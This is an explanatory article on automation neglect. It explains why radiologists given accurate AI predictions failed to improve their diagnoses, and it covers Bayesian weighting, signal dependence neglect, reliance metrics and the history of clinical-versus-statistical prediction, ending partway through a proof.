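# Automation neglect: when medical experts give accurate AI too little weight

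## What is automation neglect, and why is it studied in diagnosis?

Automation neglect is the tendency to give accurate advice from a machine less weight than its accuracy warrants. The best evidence on it comes from medicine, where artificial intelligence (AI) now matches or beats many specialists at certain diagnostic tasks, and where hospitals use it mainly to advise those specialists. Doctors often do no better with such advice than without it, although they should. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and showed them an AI's predictions for some of the cases. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses.

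The result is puzzling because extra information should not, on average, hurt a person who uses it correctly. Most of the radiologists would have scored higher if they had copied the AI every time. Their estimates moved toward the AI's predictions, so they did not ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. First, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, which is automation neglect in the strict sense. Second, they treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although both rested partly on the same features of the same image. If a shadow near the heart worries the radiologist and also raises the AI's estimate, the AI's estimate adds less than it seems to. Agarwal and colleagues call this second mistake signal dependence neglect.

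The definition does not specify a cause. A doctor may handle probabilities badly, or may reason soundly but underestimate the AI's accuracy, and an observer would see the same discounting in either case.

### Weights and outcomes

Automation bias, the opposite of automation neglect, means giving an AI's information too much weight relative to one's own. Both terms describe weights, which nobody can observe directly. Many studies use a cruder measure based on whether the AI's advice was right and whether the person took it. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance. Under-reliance corresponds only loosely to neglect, and over-reliance to bias, as a made-up example shows.

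Suppose a positive AI finding should multiply the odds of disease by nine, but a radiologist multiplies them only by three. She orders a follow-up whenever she thinks disease is more likely than not. For one patient, her own reading puts the odds at 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The AI flags the image, so she moves to 3 to 2 (60%) and orders a follow-up, but the patient turns out to be healthy. A study would record this as over-reliance, even though she gave the AI too little weight. Correct weighting would have given 9 to 2 (82%) and led to the same error. For another patient, she starts at 1 to 6 (14%). The AI flags this image too, and she moves to 3 to 6 (33%) and orders no follow-up, but the patient is ill. A study would record this as under-reliance, and here her underweighting did cause the error, because correct weighting would have given 9 to 6 (60%) and led to a follow-up.

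The weight an expert gives AI can also vary from case to case. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher in medical AI and a co-author of the radiology experiment, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI suggestions and sometimes discount valid ones.

Outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that the same people relied on AI too little in some situations and too much in others. In a trivia tournament, 23 experienced players competed alongside AI teammates. For one type of question, each team settled on an answer, saw two AI suggestions, and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could tell what the suggestions had changed. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. The rate of missed opportunities rose to 64.5% when one of the AI teammates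 agreed with a team's wrong first answer. For another type of question, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the team muted it. Teams more often relied on the AI too much on these questions, and 73% of their muting decisions came too late. Trivia lacks the stakes of a diagnosis, so we can learn little about doctors from the rates themselves, but the results make it hard to divide people into those who trust machines and those who don't.

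### Misuse and disuse

Researchers had names for both failures well before AI reached the clinic. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation in general from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator fails to monitor the machine properly or lets it distort a decision. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, an alarm that catches every true case and misfires on 5% of healthy people will produce about 50 false alarms for every true one. A nurse who learns to ignore that alarm will usually be right, but will also ignore it for the one patient who has the condition.

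*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

Automation neglect is a form of disuse, but it is harder to see than the paper-mill operators' open refusal to use the machine. A radiologist can read the AI's prediction and adjust her estimate, but by too little, and no one could tell from the hospital's records of who used the software.

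### Meehl's comparison

Psychologists had meanwhile been asking whether expert judgment was better than a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, a human judge considers the facts informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure, such as an equation or table, produces the prediction. The earliest comparison they know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable.

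Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected such studies in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. His figures for Burgess's work, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, show that two prison psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count when they forecast success on parole (85% and 80% right, against 76%) and much less accurate when they forecast failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). The psychiatrists could also leave out doubtful cases. In another early study, a 30-item scale for predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy was correct for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

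Meehl counted 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the statistical prediction was about as good as the clinician's or better. (Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie, because its statistics were inflated.) Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly.

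Later evidence was much broader and supported the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis, a pooled statistical analysis of earlier studies, covering human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. In Grove and Meehl's summary of the same work, 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms met the criteria. They counted a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was about as large as that between 50% and 60% of cases right. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 showed rough equality. The 8 that favoured the clinician had no obvious feature in common. In most of the studies, the clinicians had an advantage because they had all the information used in the formula and more.

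Almost all of this work compared experts with formulas. It rarely tested what experts do when they have the formula's answer, which is the question automation neglect raises. One study in Meehl's book did touch on this. A researcher named Melton had 14 counsellors predict the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviews of about an hour, and compared their predictions with those of an equation that used only a test score and high-school rank. Eleven counsellors did worse than the equation, and the three who did better did not beat it by a significant margin. Even when counsellors already knew the equation's answer, their predictions tended to be less accurate than that answer. This is weak evidence, because the effect was of borderline significance and the counsellors were graduate students. Still, the study outlines the modern puzzle, since the poor predictors caught up with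 the good ones once they could use the statistical table, yet the counsellors as a group tended to do worse than the equation alone.

### What diagnosis offers

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives three conditions under which Meehl's finding should be expected to hold: there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and predictions are judged only on average. Reading X-rays comes close to meeting them. The image is a digital file, a given abnormality is either present or absent, and a researcher can average the scores of hundreds of readings. Researchers can also give the same past case to an AI and to dozens of doctors with no risk to the patient.

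Automation neglect also matters in practice because rules and professional custom keep doctors involved in diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues note that most of the diagnostic tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration support a clinician rather than act alone. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that the prevailing view in the profession is that AI should complement the radiologist. Radiologists also spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. As long as a doctor signs off on each case, an accurate AI can help the patient only if the doctor gives it weight. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol think this arrangement is working badly. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a statement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025),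 as the two called for a clearer separation of roles.

There is still a good argument for keeping the doctor, because clinicians often have contextual information that the AI lacks, such as the patient's history. An opaque patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the more likely explanation if the patient has had a persistent cough, while cancer becomes more likely without one. An AI given only the image has no information about the cough. Some discounting of AI advice is therefore reasonable, and a study must show that doctors discounted it too much to demonstrate neglect.

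### Keeping score

Researchers need a reference answer to judge whether a reading was right, and medicine often has no certain one. For example, short of surgery or an autopsy, only imaging can establish that a heart is enlarged. Where a definitive test does exist, doctors tend to order it for patients who already look ill, so the confirmed cases are a skewed sample. Studies therefore score readings against a reference standard, often the pooled view of several specialists. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each abnormality in each patient, averaged the five estimates, and counted the abnormality as present if the average exceeded 50%. Accuracy in such a study means agreement with the panel. The panel can be wrong, and a radiologist who saw what all five missed would be scored as mistaken. The panel also had the patients' histories,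 which the AI lacked, so the comparison did not obviously favor the AI.

Readers are usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a reader gave a randomly chosen sick patient a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.0. The AI in the radiology experiment scored 0.85, so it ranked about 85 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the patients, a radiologist who halved all her probabilities would keep the same score. This makes it a fair way to compare readers who use the probability scale differently, but a poor measure of how much a prediction changed their probabilities.

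The studies compare three ways of deciding a case: the AI alone, the unassisted clinician, and the assisted clinician, who sees the AI's output and then decides. If assisted clinicians do no better than unassisted ones, the advice didn't help on average. If they also do worse than the AI alone, their changes to its answers made the results worse overall, at least by the chosen standard.

### Classifiers and language models

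In this literature, the word AI covers two different kinds of tool. The radiology experiments use image classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues chose CheXpert, which was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, labeled for fourteen common findings. For each new image, it returns a probability for each finding. Radiologists don't have to ask for anything, and they all see the same numbers for the same case. If a radiologist also reports her own probability, a researcher can calculate how much she changed her estimate and compare that with how much she should have changed it.

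A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, generates text in reply to text. Researchers usually test LLMs on vignettes, which are written patient cases, and in one trial GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could consult it. But a physician with access to an LLM has to decide whether to ask it anything, what to ask and which facts of the case to include, and then judge a paragraph of argument. Any confidence figure given with the answer may be of little use. In the trivia tournament, whose AI teammates ran on language models that have since been superseded, Gor and colleagues found that when the humans and the AI disagreed, using the model's stated confidence to choose between their answers was right at close to the rate of chance. A physician who does poorly with an LLM may have discounted a good answer or may never have obtained one, and researchers can't tell which from the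 final score alone.

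## How can one tell that a doctor gives AI too little weight?

The most direct test of neglect compares how far the AI's prediction moved a doctor's estimate with how far it should have moved it, but this takes a lot of data. Most studies record only yes-or-no answers and count how often people change them, and some compare only the final scores. These methods can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same doctor.

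### Putting weights on the evidence

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of an AI's finding is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that output for ill patients than for healthy ones. If the AI flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. A doctor who starts at odds of 0.25 and sees the flag should move to odds of 2.25, a probability of 69%. This is the Bayesian benchmark, as long as the flag is independent of what she has already seen.

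To compare radiologists with the benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues use a formula from the economist David Grether. It takes logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition, and attaches a weight to each term:

log posterior odds = b × log (likelihood ratio of the AI signal) + d × log (odds from one's own reading)

A Bayesian doctor gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own assessment (d = 1). Automation neglect means that b is less than d, and automation bias means that b is greater than d. For example, a doctor with b = 0.5 and d = 1 treats a likelihood ratio of 9 from the AI as if it were 3, its square root. If her odds were 0.25 before she saw the AI's prediction, they rise to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

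The definition compares the two weights with each other, so it classifies some doctors oddly. A doctor with both weights at 0.5 ends at 60%, short of the correct 69%, but she doesn't count as neglecting the AI because she discounted her own reading just as heavily. A doctor with b = 1 and d = 1.5 ends at 53%. She counts as neglecting the AI, even though she gave it full weight, because she gave her own reading too much. These cases matter less when d is close to 1, as in the radiology experiment, where Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

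### Two readings of one shadow

The example so far assumes that the flag adds evidence independent of what the doctor has already seen. Suppose instead that the doctor's 20% already reflects a shadow on the image, and that the AI reacts to such shadows too. Among patients with a shadow, it flags 90% of the ill but also 45% of the healthy. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, so the doctor's odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

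The doctor with b = 0.5 who treats the flag as independent evidence still raises her estimate to 43%, which is too high even though she underweights the AI. If she orders follow-ups above 40%, the flag leads her to order one that the evidence does not support. Full weight on the AI would have taken her to 69%, so underweighting it reduced her error. If she had recognised the overlap and kept the same b, she would have stopped at 26%, which is too low.

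This is signal dependence neglect, and it affects the AI term in the formula. A Bayesian uses the likelihood ratio among patients whose images look the same to her, while a doctor who neglects the dependence uses the ratio for patients in general. Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease, and the AI typically gives about 60% to ill patients with a certain kind of shadow and about 30% to healthy patients with the same kind of shadow. If the AI gives 30% to a patient with this shadow, the doctor should lower her estimate. If she neglects the dependence, she may raise it instead, because 30% is higher than the overall rate of 10%.

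The two mistakes also differ in the harm they can do. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if neglect is a doctor's only mistake, and d = 1, AI help never makes her decisions worse. She adjusts in the right direction but too little, so she may fail to change a decision she should have changed, but a Bayesian would also have made any change she makes. With signal dependence neglect or automation bias, AI help can make her decisions worse. So if a study finds that AI advice made doctors' decisions worse on some kind of case, neglect alone cannot explain it.

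### Estimating b and d

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities that each radiologist gave for the same patient with and without the AI. A radiologist who remembered the AI's prediction from an earlier round would spoil the comparison. Some participants therefore waited at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and others completed all their unassisted readings first.

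Working out how far the AI's prediction should have changed a radiologist's estimate is harder, because nobody can observe what she noticed in an image. Agarwal and colleagues used her unassisted probabilities for all of the patient's possible findings as a stand-in. They trained a statistical model to predict the diagnostic standard from those probabilities and the AI's predictions. The difference between the model's log-odds and the radiologist's own gave the correct update. They also computed an update that ignored any overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's, and tested which version fitted the radiologists' answers better.

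The method assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. If both responded to a feature that her probabilities do not reflect, the estimate of what the AI added will be wrong. Her readings also vary between occasions, so the unassisted probability on record may differ from the one she had in mind when she saw the AI's prediction. To correct for this variation, Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings of the same patient.

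Even a perfect estimate of b would not show whether a doctor reasons poorly or has a low opinion of the AI. A doctor who believes that the AI's flag has a likelihood ratio of only 3, and who reasons correctly, will move from 20% to 43%, the same as the doctor with b = 0.5. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) takes this point further. When people do not know the data-generating process (DGP), here the relation between an AI's outputs and the truth, there is no single Bayesian answer to compare theirs with unless the researcher makes assumptions about what they believe.

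Kovach and colleagues also found that the log-odds formula can fit badly. They asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants stated a probability, saw an AI's verdict that the person was more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. The formula implies relatively large shifts in probability for people near 50% and small ones for people who are nearly certain. But participants shifted most when the AI contradicted a near-certain belief, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a firm belief.

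Two other rules predicted their answers better. Under one, inertial updating, a person moves part of the way to the nearest belief consistent with the advice. Suppose the advice is that someone is more likely than not over 21. A person who had put the chance at 10% moves toward 50%, while a person who had put it at 70% already agrees and doesn't move. Fitting the log-odds formula to each answer separately would suggest that the first person gave the AI considerable weight and the second gave it none.

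The same patterns appeared among participants who had information about the AI's training, accuracy and error rates, so not knowing how good the AI was does not explain them. The objection is weaker for the radiologists, who saw a numerical probability rather than a verdict in words. Kovach and colleagues note that in an early version of the radiology paper, the log-odds formula, combined with signal dependence neglect, outperformed 11 other models. An estimate of b is therefore more informative about doctors who receive probabilities than about doctors who receive only an alert.

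### Counting changed answers

Studies that record only decisions need a different method. Suppose a doctor gives a yes-or-no answer on each of 200 cases, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise her own.

| Before the doctor sees the advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 7 | 3 |
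| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 163 | 37 |

The doctor first answers 150 cases correctly, and the AI answers 180 correctly. They disagree on 50 cases, and the AI is right in 40 of them. She switches to the AI's answer in 16 of those 40 cases and in 3 of the 10 where it is wrong. Under-reliance therefore leaves 24 of her errors uncorrected, and over-reliance adds 3 new ones.

As rates, these are 60% and 30%, but equal rates would not have meant equal numbers of errors. If she had made each error 30% of the time, she would have lost 12 cases to under-reliance and still only 3 to over-reliance, because only the AI was right in 40 cases and only she was right in 10. This imbalance follows from the AI's greater accuracy, since the difference between those two numbers is its 30-case lead over her. If the AI were less accurate than the doctor, the imbalance would be reversed, and usually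 rejecting its advice would lead to fewer errors than usually accepting it.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known published measures of this kind. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switched to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor in the table scores 40% (16 of 40) on the first and 70% (7 of 10) on the second.

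Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which doctor and AI agreed from the start, because a person who keeps an answer that the AI also gave may not be relying on it. An older approach includes these cases and counts every wrong final answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance. In the example, the AI was wrong 20 times, and the doctor's final answer matched its answer in 13 of those cases, an over-reliance rate of 65%. The AI was right 180 times, and she rejected its answer in 24 of those cases, an under-reliance rate of 13%. She therefore looks far too trusting under the older approach, even though the newer one finds that she rejects most of the good corrections she receives. Most of the apparent over-reliance comes from 10 cases she would have got wrong without the AI.

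Researchers have not settled on one approach. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten took the older approach and ten used the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Eight of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right. The doctor in the table took few of the AI's corrections, yet she agrees with it in 169 of 200 final answers, or 85%. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so most of the experience with these measures comes from people who were not making decisions in their own profession.

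A low rate of switching to right answers does not by itself show that people gave the AI too little weight. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw the AI's verdicts without explanations switched to its answer in 29.6% of the cases in which it could have corrected them, and kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases in which it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 29.6% as a large amount of under-reliance. But they had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although its normal accuracy was 86%. Participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own, so when they disagreed with the AI, their own answer was more likely to be right. They had no figures on the AI's accuracy, however, so their scepticism may only have been lucky.

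Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because a person may have had good reason to follow advice that proved wrong. This method also treats cases where the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right the same as cases where one was much more likely to be right.

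Researchers also need an initial answer to count switches, and in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people answered before they saw the advice. In a clinic, the AI's output may already be on the screen when the doctor opens the image. Answering first could make people more attached to their own view, although the little evidence on this is reassuring. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it from the start.

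When the answers are numbers, researchers can use a finer measure than yes or no, called the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moved toward the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their initial answer. A score of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means that they adopted it. The measure suits quantities that people estimate by averaging, such as a distance or a price, but it can mislead when the answers are probabilities. If the disease affects 10% of patients in the earlier example of the doctor who went from 20% to 43%, an AI whose flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 would report a probability of 50%. The doctor moved 23 of the 30 points toward it, for a weight of advice of 0.76, which seems generous. Yet if the two readings were independent, the right answer was 69%, higher than both her initial estimate and the AI's, and the right weight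 was 1.6, so her score was too low. If both readings rested on the same shadow, the right answer was 33% and the right weight was 0.44, so her score was too high.

### Falling short of the AI alone

The simplest method is to compare the doctor's results with AI help to the AI's results alone, which requires neither probabilities nor initial answers. The doctor in the table gets 163 cases right with AI help, while the AI alone gets 180. The difference of 17 is a net figure, so it does not measure the size of her neglect. She lost 24 cases by overriding the AI when it was right and saved 7 by overriding it when it was wrong. The 3 cases in which the AI misled her do not affect the difference, because the AI alone would have got those wrong too. The difference also does not show why her overrides did more harm than good.

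A colleague might follow the AI in 40 of the 50 disagreements, which is how often it is right, but choose those cases no better than chance. On average, she would accept 32 of its 40 right answers and reject 2 of its 10 wrong ones, for a final score of 174, still below the AI's. Whether she followed it too rarely depends on whether the images held clues to its ten mistakes, and her score is the same in either case. If they did, a careful reader could have used them to score 190 while also following the AI 40 times, so the colleague followed it often enough but in the wrong cases. If they didn't, she should have followed it every time.

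Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's initial answer and the AI's. They divide the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the clues in the images were good enough to settle all 50 disagreements, the doctor in the table got 27 fewer cases right than the ideal. She followed the AI 19 times. If she had chosen the best 19 cases in which to follow it, she would have scored 169, still 21 short of the ideal. Those 21 cases are reliance loss, and the other 6 are discrimination loss. Her colleague has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 16.

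The distinction changes how one reads existing experiments. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it somewhat more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another study about spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgments. Participants in such a study will almost always score below the AI, because nearly every override is a mistake.

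The weak point of this method is the benchmark. Every review or exam question is different, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues mainly used an estimate that treats the recorded outcomes as if a rational person could have foreseen them. This sets the benchmark too high and makes the participants' losses look larger than they were. A more cautious estimate, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

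A shortfall can also reflect a doctor's priorities. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, radiologists can differ in how bad they consider a missed disease compared with a false alarm. A doctor who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should order a follow-up whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%. If a study scores her decisions as right or wrong, and counts the AI as positive only above 50%, she will seem to override many correct negative answers, even if her probabilities are exactly a Bayesian's. Scoring her by AUC avoids this problem.

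A doctor who scores higher than the AI may still be giving it too little weight. If she knows the patient's history, that information can make up for what she loses by discounting the AI too heavily. The people who answered the LSAT questions scored higher with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone, which researchers usually count as a success. But Guo and colleagues estimated that they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

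## What happened when 227 radiologists were given AI predictions?

Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history contained the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes described the symptoms and what the doctor feared, while one consisted only of the word "Trauma". All 324 cases came from past records at Stanford University's healthcare system, so the radiologists' answers could not affect anyone's care.

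### Four conditions, three designs

Because radiologists differ widely in skill, the researchers compared each one's readings with the AI to her own readings without it. Giving the AI to only half of them would have required a much larger group to distinguish its effect from differences in skill, and radiologists are expensive. The researchers arranged the readings in three ways.

| Design | Radiologists | Readings each | Arrangement |
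|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition, with the conditions in random order |
| 2 | 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 100 | The same 50 patients twice, first without the AI and then with it |

In the first design, no radiologist saw the same patient twice, so memory could not distort the results, but the researchers could not observe how a radiologist changed her mind about a particular patient. The second design let them observe this, with the risk that she would remember the AI's prediction from an earlier session. That does not seem to have happened. Radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The third design removes this risk, but a second look at an X-ray might help by itself,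 and the researchers cannot separate that from the AI's effect. The AI's average effect on accuracy did not differ detectably between the designs.

Most participants worked for companies that read images remotely for American healthcare providers. About 14% were based in the United States, but all routinely diagnosed US patients, and about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. The 33 radiologists in the second design worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system. To check that the participants were typically skilled and took the task seriously, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with the radiologists who had first read the same X-rays at Stanford. Both groups disagreed with the expert panel about 19% of the time on the two findings in the main analysis.

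Those two findings are broad. Airspace opacity means part of the lung looks whiter than it should, and cardiomediastinal abnormality means something is unusual about the heart or the space between the lungs. For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely she thought it was. If she had not ruled it out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Before they began, the participants read how a Stanford team had developed the AI, saw its accuracy on each finding, and looked at 50 randomly chosen X-rays alongside its predictions. They were told that it performed at or near expert level and used only the image. To start, they had to correctly answer questions about the task, such as whether the AI took the clinical history into account and what a prediction of 80% meant.

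### No gain on average

Without AI help, the radiologists' estimates differed from the AI's by about 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed that gap by 18.3% but brought the radiologists no closer to the panel's verdict. Agarwal and colleagues measure error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 100% if the panel judged the abnormality present and 0% if it did not. A radiologist who gives a 30% probability to an abnormality the patient doesn't have is 30 points off. With only the X-ray, radiologists were 22.6 points off on average. Seeing the AI's predictions increased this average by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. An improvement of more than about half a point is therefore unlikely, so the study was large enough to detect a worthwhile gain. The radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient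 with the AI.

The researchers showed that a gain in accuracy was possible by using a simple statistical formula to combine each radiologist's unassisted estimate with the AI's prediction. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, and outperformed 86% of the radiologists. Among patients with similar AI predictions, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the abnormality, so they were noticing something that the AI's prediction did not reflect.

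Clinical history did help, by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. This is the paper's evidence that radiologists have useful contextual information, but the size of the benefit depends on who sets the standard. The panel had also read the histories, so a radiologist who saw the history might move closer to the panel simply because they shared the same information. Agarwal and colleagues also scored each radiologist against the others' answers. The benefit of the history grew to 1.4 points when those peers had seen the histories and disappeared when they had seen only the X-rays. A panel with more information is probably closer to the truth, so the benefit may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

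The AI's superiority also depends on using the panel as the standard. It was better than 78% of the radiologists when scored against the panel, but only 43% when scored against peers who had the histories. The peer standard favours the typical participant because it counts any mistake that most of them share as correct. But the panel's five chest specialists came from one hospital and may share habits too, and nobody knows the true answer for most of these patients. If the peers were nearer the truth, the AI would deserve less weight than the panel's standard implies. The radiologists' failure to improve does not depend on using the panel, because they also did slightly worse with the AI when scored against either set of peers. The AI helped most when the standard was the panel's average probability instead of a yes or no, and even then it reduced the error by only 0.6 points.

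The choice of findings is another limit. The preregistration of the second design, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal 2022), listed two pooled groups as primary: all findings, and all findings with AI predictions. The paper's main text instead concentrates on the two broad findings, though it describes them as also preregistered. The pooled results also show no average benefit from the AI.

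The AI was better than 89% of the radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but better than only 42% at detecting edema, a build-up of fluid. CheXpert dates from 2019 and reduces each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels. Radiologists would lose more accuracy by discounting a more accurate classifier, but the experiment can't show whether they would give it more weight.

### Neither distrust nor low stakes

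In a survey at the end, 16% of the radiologists said they thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Of the 104 who added a comment about the tool, 57 called it helpful and 2 seemed confused by it, according to a language model that the researchers used to sort the comments. Outright distrust is therefore an unlikely explanation for most participants, though a radiologist could think the AI accurate and still trust her own judgment more.

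Radiologists may also have given the AI too little weight because they had little at stake. Some randomly chosen participants in the first and third designs could win a $120 bonus, and they had the best chance of winning if they reported their best estimates. When radiologists had no clinical history, seeing the AI's predictions moved them 5.4 points closer to the AI if they could win the bonus and 3.3 points closer if they couldn't. This hints that incentives make people pay more attention to the AI, but a joint test of all the differences between the groups was compatible with chance (p = 0.17), and the bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.95). Even with the bonus, the stakes were far lower than in a real diagnosis, where missing a disease can harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit.

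### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

The average effect was close to zero because gains on some patients offset losses on others. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists who saw its prediction gave assessments closer to the panel's. When its prediction was in the middle of the scale, their assessments were further from the panel's and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up.

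The losses are the important part of this result, because correct use of extra information should not produce them. But they are not enough to show that radiologists misused the AI predictions, because the measure rewards overconfidence. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain appearance have the abnormality. A radiologist who gives each of them 20% will be 32 points off on average (80 points for one patient in five, and 20 for the rest). One who gives each of them 0% will be only 20 points off. So if an uncertain AI prediction correctly persuades her to raise her estimate from 0% to 20%, her measured error will rise from 20 points to 32 even though her estimate has improved.

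Two other results suggest that this quirk does not fully explain the losses. Wrong decisions also rose, although that measure is imperfect too, because it counts an unnecessary follow-up as heavily as a missed disease. More convincingly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a Bayesian with the same information would have scored on the same measure. The Bayesian improved over the whole range of AI predictions, including the middle, where the radiologists got worse.

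The researchers also grouped the readings by the estimate the radiologist gave without AI. The AI made readings more accurate when the radiologist had been uncertain, and less accurate when she had been confident that nothing was wrong. This comparison calls for more caution, because a radiologist's readings vary by chance. If she gives a healthy patient an estimate of 2% once, she will probably give a slightly higher one the next time, with or without AI. Grouping patients by the first estimate can therefore make the AI seem to worsen readings even if it has no effect. Grouping them by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the AI always gives the same prediction for the same X-ray.

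### Why neglect alone cannot explain the harm

Automation neglect could explain a small gain or none, but not the losses. A doctor whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight never makes worse decisions with it than without it, and this can be proved for any threshold she uses.

A doctor's own reading gives her log-odds x of disease, and she orders a follow-up if her final log-odds are at least t. Given everything she has already seen, the AI's prediction should change her log-odds by u, which is positive if the prediction is evidence of disease and negative if it is evidence against. A Bayesian's final log-odds are x + u. A doctor whose only mistake is automation neglect gives her own reading full weight (d = 1) but adjusts by only a fraction b of the right amount, so her final log-odds are x + bu.

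1. Suppose that she would not have ordered a follow-up on her own, but orders one after seeing the AI's prediction. Then x is below t, and x + bu is at or above it.
2. This means that bu is positive, and therefore u is positive too. The prediction really is evidence of disease.
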